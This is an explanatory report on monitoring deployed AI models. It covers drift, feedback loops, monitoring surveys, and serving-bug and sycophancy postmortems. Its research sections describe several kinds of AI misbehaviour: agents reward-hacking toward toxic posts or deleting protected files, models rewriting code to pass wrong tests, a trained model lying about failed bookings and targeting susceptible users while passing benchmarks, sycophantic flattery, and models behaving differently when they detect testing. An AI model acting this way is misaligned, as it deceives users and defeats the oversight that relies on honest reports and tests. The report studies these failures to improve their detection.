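# Monitoring deployed AI models at scale: how users and surroundings change them, and how they change users and surroundings

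## What is post-deployment monitoring, and why is testing before release not enough?

Post-deployment monitoring is the continuous or repeated measurement of an AI system after people have begun to use it for real tasks. It includes counting errors automatically, reading stored conversations, surveying users and collecting accident reports. Other industries have long monitored their products. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which tracks the effects of medicines on whole populations, and the boards that investigate transport accidents, whose work has sharply cut deaths, though only in high-income countries.

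The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a working definition of post-deployment monitoring for AI in March 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any type of measurement as monitoring, and starts the post-deployment period when a system is at least partly in operation. Measurements made during a limited trial therefore count as post-deployment monitoring if people are using the system for actual work.

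The company that trains a model is its developer, and a company that builds the model into a product or service is a deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a railway company puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about tickets and refunds. The system keeps a log of each conversation, which is a record of what it received, produced and did. The log contains the traveller's question and the chatbot's answer, and may also show that the chatbot looked something up in the timetable. The chatbot's traffic is the whole stream of requests it receives.

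In December, a strike leads many travellers to ask the chatbot about refunds, a topic that was rare when the company tested it. In January, the company shortens its refund deadline from 28 days to 14. Travellers still ask the same question, but the answer that was right in December is now wrong. Both events are examples of distribution shift, which practitioners also call drift. The strike changed the inputs, while the new deadline changed the relation between an input and its right answer.

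The chatbot can also cause changes itself. Suppose it recommends the 9.15 as the quiet train. If enough people take the advice, the train fills up, the recommendation becomes false, and users complain to the chatbot about crowding. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the world and those changes alter its inputs. If the company trains the next version of the chatbot on those conversations, the current version's outputs also affect the training data.

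To catch bad answers, the company runs a classifier, a program that assigns each answer to a category, such as "promises a refund the rules do not allow" or "acceptable". The company could build a small program for the purpose, or it could instruct a second language model to read each conversation and classify the answer. A language model used this way is called a model grader, or often "LLM-as-a-judge" in the technical literature. Both kinds of classifier make two sorts of mistake. A false positive is an alarm about a correct answer, which takes a member of staff a few minutes to check. A false negative is a wrong promise classified as acceptable, which can do much more harm. Rao and colleagues cite a real case in which an airline was liable for bad advice that its chatbot gave a passenger.

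### Where tests before release fall short

Developers now commonly test their models before release. Rao and colleagues call these tests valuable but note that most take place in controlled settings, and that a model can answer the same request differently on different occasions. Any test therefore samples only some of the answers a model could give. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 questions of a certain type, a developer who asks 1,000 such questions before release has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905). If users then ask a million such questions a day, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers daily.

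Larger tests can help with variability, but they can't cover uses that nobody has thought of. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes this point, although its main purpose is to argue for more testing before release. It gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out intermediate steps significantly improved its performance. The model had this ability at release, but nobody had tested for it. Users may similarly discover new applications, or new ways to phrase a request that get past a safeguard.

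The system that people use may also differ from the one that the developer tested. Stein and Dunlop observe that a model's performance may change when a deployer connects it to a web browser or a calculator. The model may also interact with other AI systems, with effects that testing each system alone would not show. The developer may also retrain the model on data from deployment or give it new tools. Shevlane and colleagues call for a new evaluation before any update that could increase risk, and for repeating the whole process when the changes are large.

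Tests also rarely reproduce the effects of time. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes testing before release as episodic, while users, environments and attackers keep changing. It argues that a fixed checklist applied to a model's outputs before release cannot, even in principle, detect harms that build up over months of interaction, such as emotional dependency on a chatbot or the loss of a skill that the user no longer practises. This seems right for such checklists, since no single answer contains the harm. A long trial with volunteers before general release might still detect these harms, but a developer who releases several models a year would have trouble waiting for the result.

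A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well in the test but not in real use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, weakens even broad and lengthy tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Some developers now look for the problem in their own traffic. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model grader to compare how often the model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in deployment.

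Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". The tests are still needed, because monitoring finds a harm only once it has begun, and *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) points out that early detection allows more thorough and cheaper remedies. The paper also describes how monitoring can improve the tests. An FDA database of medical device incidents contained failures that differed by race, and those records informed new guidelines on who should take part in pre-market trials.

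Because of the same limits, Shevlane and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages. The developer starts with a small deployment, monitors it, designs new tests around anything unexpected, and widens access as evidence of safety accumulates. It can adjust or end the deployment at any point. This approach depends on two conditions that are recurring problems in monitoring: early users must resemble later ones, and the developer must be able to see what matters in what users do.

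### Influence runs in both directions

Users and surroundings change what a model receives, and so what it produces. For example, a strike may change what travellers ask, an attacker may hide instructions in a web page that the model reads, or a deployer may connect a new tool. A company that stores its logs has at least a chance of seeing this influence, because the logs contain both the changed input and the changed output.

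The model also changes its users and surroundings, and the log reveals much less about these changes. Suppose the railway chatbot answers every question correctly for a year. Travellers stop checking the timetable themselves, and ticket-office staff, who used to explain the fare rules twenty times a day, forget half of them. Then the chatbot goes down for an afternoon and nobody can work out the cheapest fare. A classifier that had read every answer from that year would have flagged nothing, because the answers were correct and the change was in what people knew and did.

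According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the habit of trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. The report also says that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and less social contact. Researchers learn about such changes by questioning or observing users over time. Chat logs may hold hints, such as ever longer sessions late at night, but a person who was already lonely and a person the chatbot has made lonelier can leave identical logs.

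Some of the model's influence does return to the log through feedback loops, as with the complaints about the crowded 9.15. The company sees a shift in its inputs, but nothing in the log identifies the chatbot as the cause. Someone has to suspect the connection and check it against passenger counts.

Harm can also be spread too thinly to show up in any one conversation. Rao and colleagues take up a question from editors of a public database of AI incidents about how a reporting system can record a harm that affects thousands of people but may be invisible in each case. For example, if a model screening job applications were slightly biased, each rejection would look defensible, and the bias would be visible only across many decisions.

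### Three kinds of information, and who holds them

If logs show only part of what happens, we also need to know what other evidence can be collected and who has it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the evidence into three kinds. Stein and Dunlop had earlier posed a simple question for each kind.

| Kind of information | Question | Examples | Who usually has it |
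|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Who uses AI? | Volume of requests by industry or region; minutes of downtime per month | Model hosts, the companies on whose servers the model runs |
| Application usage | How do people use it? | Purpose of a request; degree of tool use; chat logs, anonymised and shared with consent | Application developers |
| Incidents and impacts | Which harms does it cause? | Refused requests and closed accounts; accident reports; changes in employment | Mostly outside observers, who piece it together |

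How much a company can see of a model's use depends on its place in the supply chain. Mistral, a French developer, trained the model Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it on its Azure servers, where other firms use it to build applications. Duolingo, the language-learning company, built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. In these arrangements, the application developer receives the users' conversations. The host processes them too, but its customers often expect it not to look at them, so it may analyse them only anonymously, for safety or commercial reasons. A model developer that neither hosts the model nor provides the application may see almost nothing of how it is used. According to an index of company transparency quoted by Rao and colleagues, developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and passes the information on.

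Monitoring is harder for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. When a large cloud company hosts such a model, the company still holds the usage data. Stein and colleagues expect that collecting this data at scale would be difficult once individuals and small firms run the model on their own machines.

The paper's main argument, reflected in the word "interconnected" in its title, is that each kind of information is weak alone. In the screening of job applications, for example, integration data might show that many employers rely on the same few models. Application data would show whether those employers let the model reject people or only sort applications, and impact data would show who failed to get interviews. With all three, a regulator could tell one employer's bad practice from a single flaw repeated across an industry, and could direct the remedy at the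 right company.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the data they want. Users who agree to share their chats know that someone will read them, so the sample is biased. A company that must publish its misuse figures has a reason to detect less misuse. Request volumes by industry may reveal market gaps to competitors. They propose that governments collect and combine the data, since no single company can. How far the law requires companies to share data is a separate question, but as of early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described most AI risk management as voluntary.

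### What practitioners told NIST

The NIST document is the broadest recent survey of the obstacles to post-deployment monitoring. Most of its authors worked at the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff (33 attendees), one for invited outside specialists (26), and one for members of a larger consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, but the acknowledgements mention about 200 external experts and an appendix gives a total of over 250 participants. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks and paper excerpts by theme.

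Rao and colleagues identified six categories of monitoring. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service stays up. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse, and compliance monitoring looks for breaches of laws and rules. The last category, large-scale impacts, covers whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

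The results are limited because the remarks are anonymous and come from notes, not recordings, and the literature search ended in June 2025. The document is good evidence of which problems practitioners keep running into, but it contains no estimate of how common or costly they are.

Several of those problems concern how AI systems and their users and surroundings change each other. Participants thought that the field pays too little attention to feedback loops between people and AI systems. Human factors made up a larger share of their discussion than of the published papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues take this difference as a possible sign that research has neglected the human side. Participants also wanted more attention paid to what telemetry, the usage data that systems send back automatically, reveals about how people use them. Companies may therefore already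 hold some evidence of how people adapt to these systems that nobody has analysed for that purpose.

Other gaps concern the measuring itself, and they make one another worse. Drift is hard to detect. When the inputs change, a company can in principle notice from its logs alone, by comparing this month's questions with last month's. When the right answers change, the logs may look the same as before, so the company needs ground truth, meaning a set of cases labeled with the correct answer. According to one paper in the NIST review, such labels often arrive late after deployment, are expensive, or don't exist. Someone can check the railway's refund rule in the rulebook, but it is far from clear what would count as the correct answer to a request to improve a cover letter or talk through a divorce.

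People can make judgements where no rulebook exists, but human review cannot keep pace with fast rollouts. A company with a million conversations a day would need 5,000 reviewers, each reading 200 a day, to see every conversation once. Model graders can handle that volume, and participants asked how to combine them with human annotation. But graders also make mistakes, and a company can only learn their rates of false positives and false negatives by checking a sample of their verdicts against trustworthy labels. Automation therefore still requires human judgement on a sample, without which the company cannot tell how many alarms are false or how many problems the grader missed.

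A further limit is that Rao and colleagues define monitoring as covering only the AI system and the components that interact directly with it. To keep monitoring tractable, they exclude societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. That boundary is sensible for an engineering document, but it leaves out much of the integration data and many of the impact data that Stein and colleagues want to link. Even the category of large-scale impacts covers only properties of the system that have wide effects. A chatbot's tendency to encourage dependence would count, but the rate of loneliness among its users would not. A railway that followed the definition strictly would learn whether its chatbot was accurate, available, secure and well liked, but not whether passengers without a smartphone had stopped travelling since the ticket offices closed.

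## How do users and surroundings change a deployed model's behaviour?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one. The text a user reads therefore depends on the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the context (all the text the model receives with a request) and the serving system (the hardware, software and settings that run the model). The behaviour of the service as a whole also depends on the mix of requests people send. Users and surroundings can change all four, and a change to each leaves different evidence.

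### New users and new uses

A service's failure rate can change while the model stays exactly the same. Sort the traffic into kinds of request, and let s be the share of each kind and f the model's failure rate on it. The overall failure rate is then

F = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + s₃f₃ + …

Suppose 1% of requests ask for personal advice, and the model handles 2% of those and 0.1% of all other requests badly. The overall rate of bad answers, F, is then 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 12 in 10,000. If personal advice grows to 10% of requests, F rises to 29 in 10,000.

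OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus of its safety work. This change increased the potential harm from behaviour that the model already had. Flattering the author of a weak cover letter may lose them an interview, but flattering a person who has decided to stop taking their medication could do far more damage.

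Some new uses fall outside the existing safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company's first protections for people in distress focused on acute self-harm. It gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible, and enthusiastically says they can drive 24 hours a day. ChatGPT might miss the danger and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. A classifier that looks for self-harm would probably not flag this conversation, because the user is cheerful and doesn't want to be hurt.

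To detect changes by this route, a company needs a log of what people ask about, sorted by topic and compared month by month. It can multiply the new shares by the failure rates from its tests to estimate how F has changed. A growing "other" category suggests that people have found uses it has no tests for. Even a small share can involve many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million, so a use that only 0.1% of them adopt involves half a million people. The topic log doesn't measure whether the answers are good, so the company still has to write tests for each new use and grade a sample of the real answers.

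### Context that builds up

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next. To continue a conversation, the chat software sends the earlier exchange again with each new message, so the fortieth message may come with the previous thirty-nine and all the model's replies. The software may also add notes from previous conversations (as ChatGPT's memory feature does), documents from a search, and results from tools the model has used. All this text affects the probability of each next token, so the same question can get different answers at the start and end of a conversation.

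In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The statement establishes that the problem exists in real use, but OpenAI gave no rate for such failures.

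OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update that October led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The Decoder reported that scores rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related responses and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependency, and that OpenAI described the updated model as over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. For the accompanying safety tests, OpenAI used model graders to compare the default models of August 15 and October 3.

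As a later remedy, OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which give the model safety-relevant context from earlier on. With GPT‑5.5 Instant, a newer default model, the summaries improved safe-response performance by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because the model goes on to read any mistake in a summary as part of its context.

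These figures show that one version or set-up does better than another, but not how much a given model gets worse as a conversation lengthens. Measuring that would require comparing the 95% reliability in long conversations with the same model's reliability in short conversations about the same problems.

Longer conversations would contain failures more often even if safeguards didn't weaken, because they give the model more chances to fail. If every reply had the same 0.1% chance of breaking a safeguard, 1% of 10-reply conversations would contain a failure, compared with 18% of 200-reply conversations. The log therefore has to record where in the conversation each failure occurred. Even then, a higher failure rate late in conversations could reflect differences between users, since people who send a chatbot 200 messages probably differ from those who leave after ten.

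A controlled test can show whether a long conversation leads to a bad answer because of its content or its length. The developer gives the model the same final message after a short history, the real long history, and a harmless history as long as the real one. If only the real history leads to the bad answer, the cause is something in its content. If both long histories do and the short one doesn't, the cause is length. OpenAI has said it is adding evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health, which could supply the long histories for this test.

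Memory can carry context from one conversation into another. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree) worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) describes a related experiment in which models wrote replies in the role of particular social media users. Without samples of a user's writing, the models produced few toxic replies. With 30 of that user's tweets in the prompt, the safety controls could weaken and let harmful content through, and the models tended to amplify the more extreme or emotional parts of those tweets. Role-playing is an unusual task, so the result may not apply to an ordinary assistant that remembers its user, but it suggests that developers should test memory features with the histories of angry users as well as pleasant ones.

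Tool results can also mislead a model. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a program, run it against some tests, and revise it when a test fails. They deliberately included some tests with wrong answers. In one example, a model wrote a program that passed every correct test, including 16 that were hidden from the model. After seeing the program fail a wrong test, the model changed it to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Both open-weight and proprietary models did this. Training on examples with wrong feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

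Diagnosing any of these cases requires a log of the exact context the model received, including memory notes, retrieved documents and tool results, and not just the visible chat. With this log, an engineer can remove one item at a time and rerun the request to find which one changed the answer. The same method would expose a web page with hidden instructions.

### When a model reads the results of its own actions

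Context can also build up in a loop. Suppose a newspaper asks an agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, to increase engagement with its stories on social media. The agent posts "Rail fares will rise by 4% in January". It then reads the post's like and reply counts and, with these in its context, writes a new post meant to do better: "Rail fares are going up again. Who is this for?" This gets more replies. By the fifth round it has written "They are robbing you, and they think you're too stupid to notice." Nobody has retrained the model or asked it to be rude, but the newspaper didn't ask it to be civil either, and angrier posts got more engagement.

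Alexander Pan and three colleagues described this effect in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). According to *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Pan's team had GPT-4 act as a Twitter agent that tried to increase engagement, and its tweets became more toxic. In a different task, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to complete as much of the job as possible.

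Wan and colleagues give a formal definition. Let u be the user's instruction and τₜ the record of the agent's actions and observations up to step t. People could score this record for helpfulness, R_h, and for safety, R_s. In-context reward hacking occurs when

R_h(u, τₜ) > R_h(u, τ₁) while R_s(u, τₜ) < R_s(u, τ₁).

In the newspaper's case, the later posts do better at the task it set but are worse by a standard it forgot to state.

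To find out how often this happens, Wan and colleagues reran the engagement task with the topics from the 2024 experiment. They scored each tweet's toxicity with Perspective API and used a rank statistic (Kendall's coefficient) to decide whether toxicity tended to rise over a run. They also gave models tasks with simulated tools and had GPT-4 identify unsafe behaviour. The results below are for models without added safeguards.

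| Model | Runs in which toxicity tended to rise | Rate of unsafe behaviour in tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 33.1% |

If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half of all runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 alone would be weak evidence. The figures for the other three models are harder to explain by chance, and the average trend was statistically significant for all four. The models are now old, and GPT-3.5 also judged engagement, so the experiment didn't test whether a human audience would have rewarded the same tweets.

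Faults in the surroundings can strengthen the effect. When the simulated tools returned no errors, the GPT-3.5 agent behaved unsafely in 10% of tasks. With up to two errors per task, the rate was 32%. With up to three, it fell to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up early. GPT-4 showed no such rise, so errors don't push every model towards unsafe workarounds.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* reports related behaviour in GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller OpenAI models, which could learn to game a task's specification just by reflecting on earlier attempts within the context. The false test results in Chen and colleagues' work are another example, because the programs came to satisfy the feedback while failing at the real task.

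Developers can mitigate some of these changes without retraining the model. Wan and colleagues had the model write down safety constraints before it started, then generate and recombine several candidate actions and choose a safe one. This cut the share of GPT-4 runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 37%. In a test on tool tasks with three starting candidates, the method increased the number of model calls per task from 4.6 to 24.4, a considerable expense for a company that runs agents all day.

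A classifier that checks posts one by one may miss the drift, because each post can be only slightly more toxic than the last. The company's dashboard may even show success, since engagement is rising. The drift is visible in the trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's steps and results. A developer can compare the first and later rounds of each run, or put the agent in a simulated loop before release and plot both engagement and toxicity by round.

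### Changes around fixed weights

Developers often change the software around a model even when they don't change its weights. They move requests between servers, rewrite the system prompt (instructions that the product adds to every conversation), and adjust how long the model reasons before it answers. For instance, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. After such a change, a user can type the same words into the same product and get an answer from a different model.

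Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes accidental changes of this kind in detail. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip and through several cloud companies. In August and early September 2025, three bugs overlapped.

A bug that began on August 5 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer contexts. At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected can exceed the share of requests because each person sends many requests. Even at 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independently routed requests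 would have had about a 30% chance of hitting the bug. But the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who landed on a wrong server tended to return to it, so the bug affected some people much more than average.

A second fault, a misconfiguration on August 25, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English might have seen Thai characters in the answer, and others got obvious syntax errors in their code.

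The remaining bug affected how some servers selected tokens. To save time, these servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic added for another problem in December 2024 happened to hide this bug until engineers removed the workaround in August. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next.

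Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and tried changes on small groups first. The evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one bad line of code and then corrects it may still pass a coding test, even though the user notices something is wrong. Symptoms also varied across platforms, which made the cause harder to find. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them to a standard load-balancing change.

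Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. Most users would want to keep these limits, but the limits made the investigation depend on people who reported problems.

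Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration on September 2 and began releasing a fix for the routing on September 4. It rolled back the change behind the token-selection bug on September 4 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and on September 12 for Claude Opus 3. It promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy.

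Seven months later it had to publish another postmortem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new round of complaints to three product changes in March and April 2026:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much faster answers. Users disliked the bargain, and the company reversed it on April 7.
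- On March 26, it introduced a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. One of a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

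The API, the direct connection through which other companies' software uses the model, was unaffected, so a test that sent questions straight to the model would have found nothing wrong. Testing the product didn't help much either, because many staff used a different build from the public one, the caching bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment suppressed it in most command-line sessions. After several weeks of internal testing, the original evaluations had shown no decline from the word limits.

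Users had some of the missing evidence on their own computers. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but it describes similar symptoms. The audit shows that counting an agent's actions, such as how many files it reads before an edit, can reveal a decline that a benchmark misses.

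The most useful log for this route records the configuration behind every answer: the server pool, software build, system prompt version and effort setting. Engineers can then compare quality between configurations on the same day, when the mix of users is roughly the same. They should also send a fixed set of requests through every path that real traffic takes, including long and resumed sessions. Neither measure requires reading private conversations. A simple automated check for unexpected characters, which Anthropic added afterwards, would have had a good chance of catching the Thai characters.

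### Training on users' reactions

Developers can also train a model on users' reactions, such as ratings. An agent's drift within a session disappears when the session ends, but training changes the model's weights, so users' influence carries over to the next version and can reach people who never rated anything.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI says it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

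During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

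A small calculation shows how this can happen, using invented numbers because OpenAI did not publish its weights. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer 0.5 + 0.4w. The honest answer scores higher only while w is below 0.375, so a modest increase in w can make the same training process favour flattery, even though each signal still gives both answers the same scores as before.

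OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided to trust the positive signals from users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

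OpenAI could hardly have detected the problem from the A/B test. The test measured preferences between answers, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on those ratings. A model that has learned to please raters will also please them in the test. The expert testers were valuable because their judgement did not depend on the ratings.

After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching early use and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, which required no retraining and so quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

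OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and give people more control over ChatGPT's personality. In the longer post a few days later, OpenAI said it would change its release process by adding evaluations for sycophancy, treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and announcing even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The commitment to block a launch on qualitative evidence seems the most important, since in April the company had such evidence and overruled it. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but it is still imperfect, because a person who has come to depend on constant reassurance may stay satisfied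 for a long time.

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned of a more extreme version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and gave feedback. The team repeatedly collected conversations, marked the especially good and bad ones, and retrained the model on them. The scenarios included therapy-like conversations, political questions, requests for advice on a risky action, and a booking service whose tool always failed.

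Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy scenario, the model began encouraging drug use or violence when the simulated user wanted approval. In the booking scenario, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because the user could not see the error message and rewarded reports of success.

The team then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful validation. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while it continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice. This policy earns more reward than treating everyone the same, because the susceptible users reward harmful validation and the others reward appropriate advice.

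Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users were susceptible, a reviewer who read 100 random therapy conversations would expect to find about two with susceptible users. If therapy made up 1% of all traffic, such conversations would be one in 5,000 overall. Williams and colleagues also ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's.

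The attempted remedies had limited success. The team mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Benchmark scores improved anyway, so a developer might have concluded that the model was safer. The team also used another model to veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model had trouble detecting this as harmful.

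The users in this experiment were simulated, with susceptibility written into their profiles. Real people are less uniform and leave less obvious clues. Williams and colleagues argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers, and they found the targeting even when the profiles did not describe users as gullible. They also saw harmful behaviour emerge in larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment doesn't establish that any commercial model has learned to target people in this way, but it does show that average ratings and general benchmarks would be poor evidence that a model has not learned to do so.

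Later results are more mixed. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the social media task, after training with the more detailed of two methods, Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of comparisons with its original version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama-3.1-8B also became more popular under the same training, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Harmful content rose in most of the other tests, usually by smaller amounts. The size and even the direction of the risk from optimising for approval can therefore depend on the model and the task.

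El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), participants said its product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Behaviour learned from simulated audiences can therefore work on real ones, though this test measured persuasion rather than deception.

To detect this route, a developer must record which conversations and ratings went into each version. It can then compare the old and new weights on the same prompts, using a measure that wasn't used in training, such as expert judgements of honesty. The comparison should include prompts from the training conversations and report results separately for different kinds of user, because an average could hide a change in a group as small as 2% of users. Only the developer can do this properly, since outsiders don't have those conversations.

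### Telling the routes apart

When users complain that a model has become worse, they rarely know why. The developer can narrow down the cause by rerunning a stored set of old requests, each with its full context, through the current product. It runs each request many times because the answers vary by chance. If the answers are no worse than before, the likely causes are a new mix of requests or longer and stranger contexts, and the developer can check for these by comparing recent traffic with older traffic by topic and length. If the answers are worse, the developer can run the current weights on a known-good reference system. The fault is probably in the weights if the answers are still bad there, and in the serving system or the product if they are good.

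This works best when few things change at once, which is seldom true of a busy service. Anthropic's changes in 2026 affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague general decline. OpenAI rolled back all the April changes to GPT-4o in one step. That was the right way to protect users, but it could not show how much each change had contributed, and OpenAI offered its explanation only as an early assessment. Finding the cause is slower. Anthropic identified the harmful word limits by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring each line's effect.

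## How do deployed models change their users and surroundings?

Rerunning stored requests can show a developer whether its model has changed, but not whether the model has changed its users or the world they ask about. A model can change both while its measured accuracy improves, and a small body of mathematics explains how.

### Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default, it charges them more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence their own outcomes.

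Most machine learning theory assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution of cases that arises when a model with parameters θ (the numbers it has learned) is in use. A loss function ℓ(Z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases it helps to produce:

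PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on cases drawn from D(θₛ). Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives the same model.

Suppose the railway chatbot tells travellers how many days a refund will take. Before it gave estimates, refunds took 10 days on average. Now the refund office treats the estimate as a deadline and does other work first, so when the chatbot estimates θ days, the average refund takes 10 + 0.5θ days. The railway retrains the chatbot on the latest refunds before releasing each new version.

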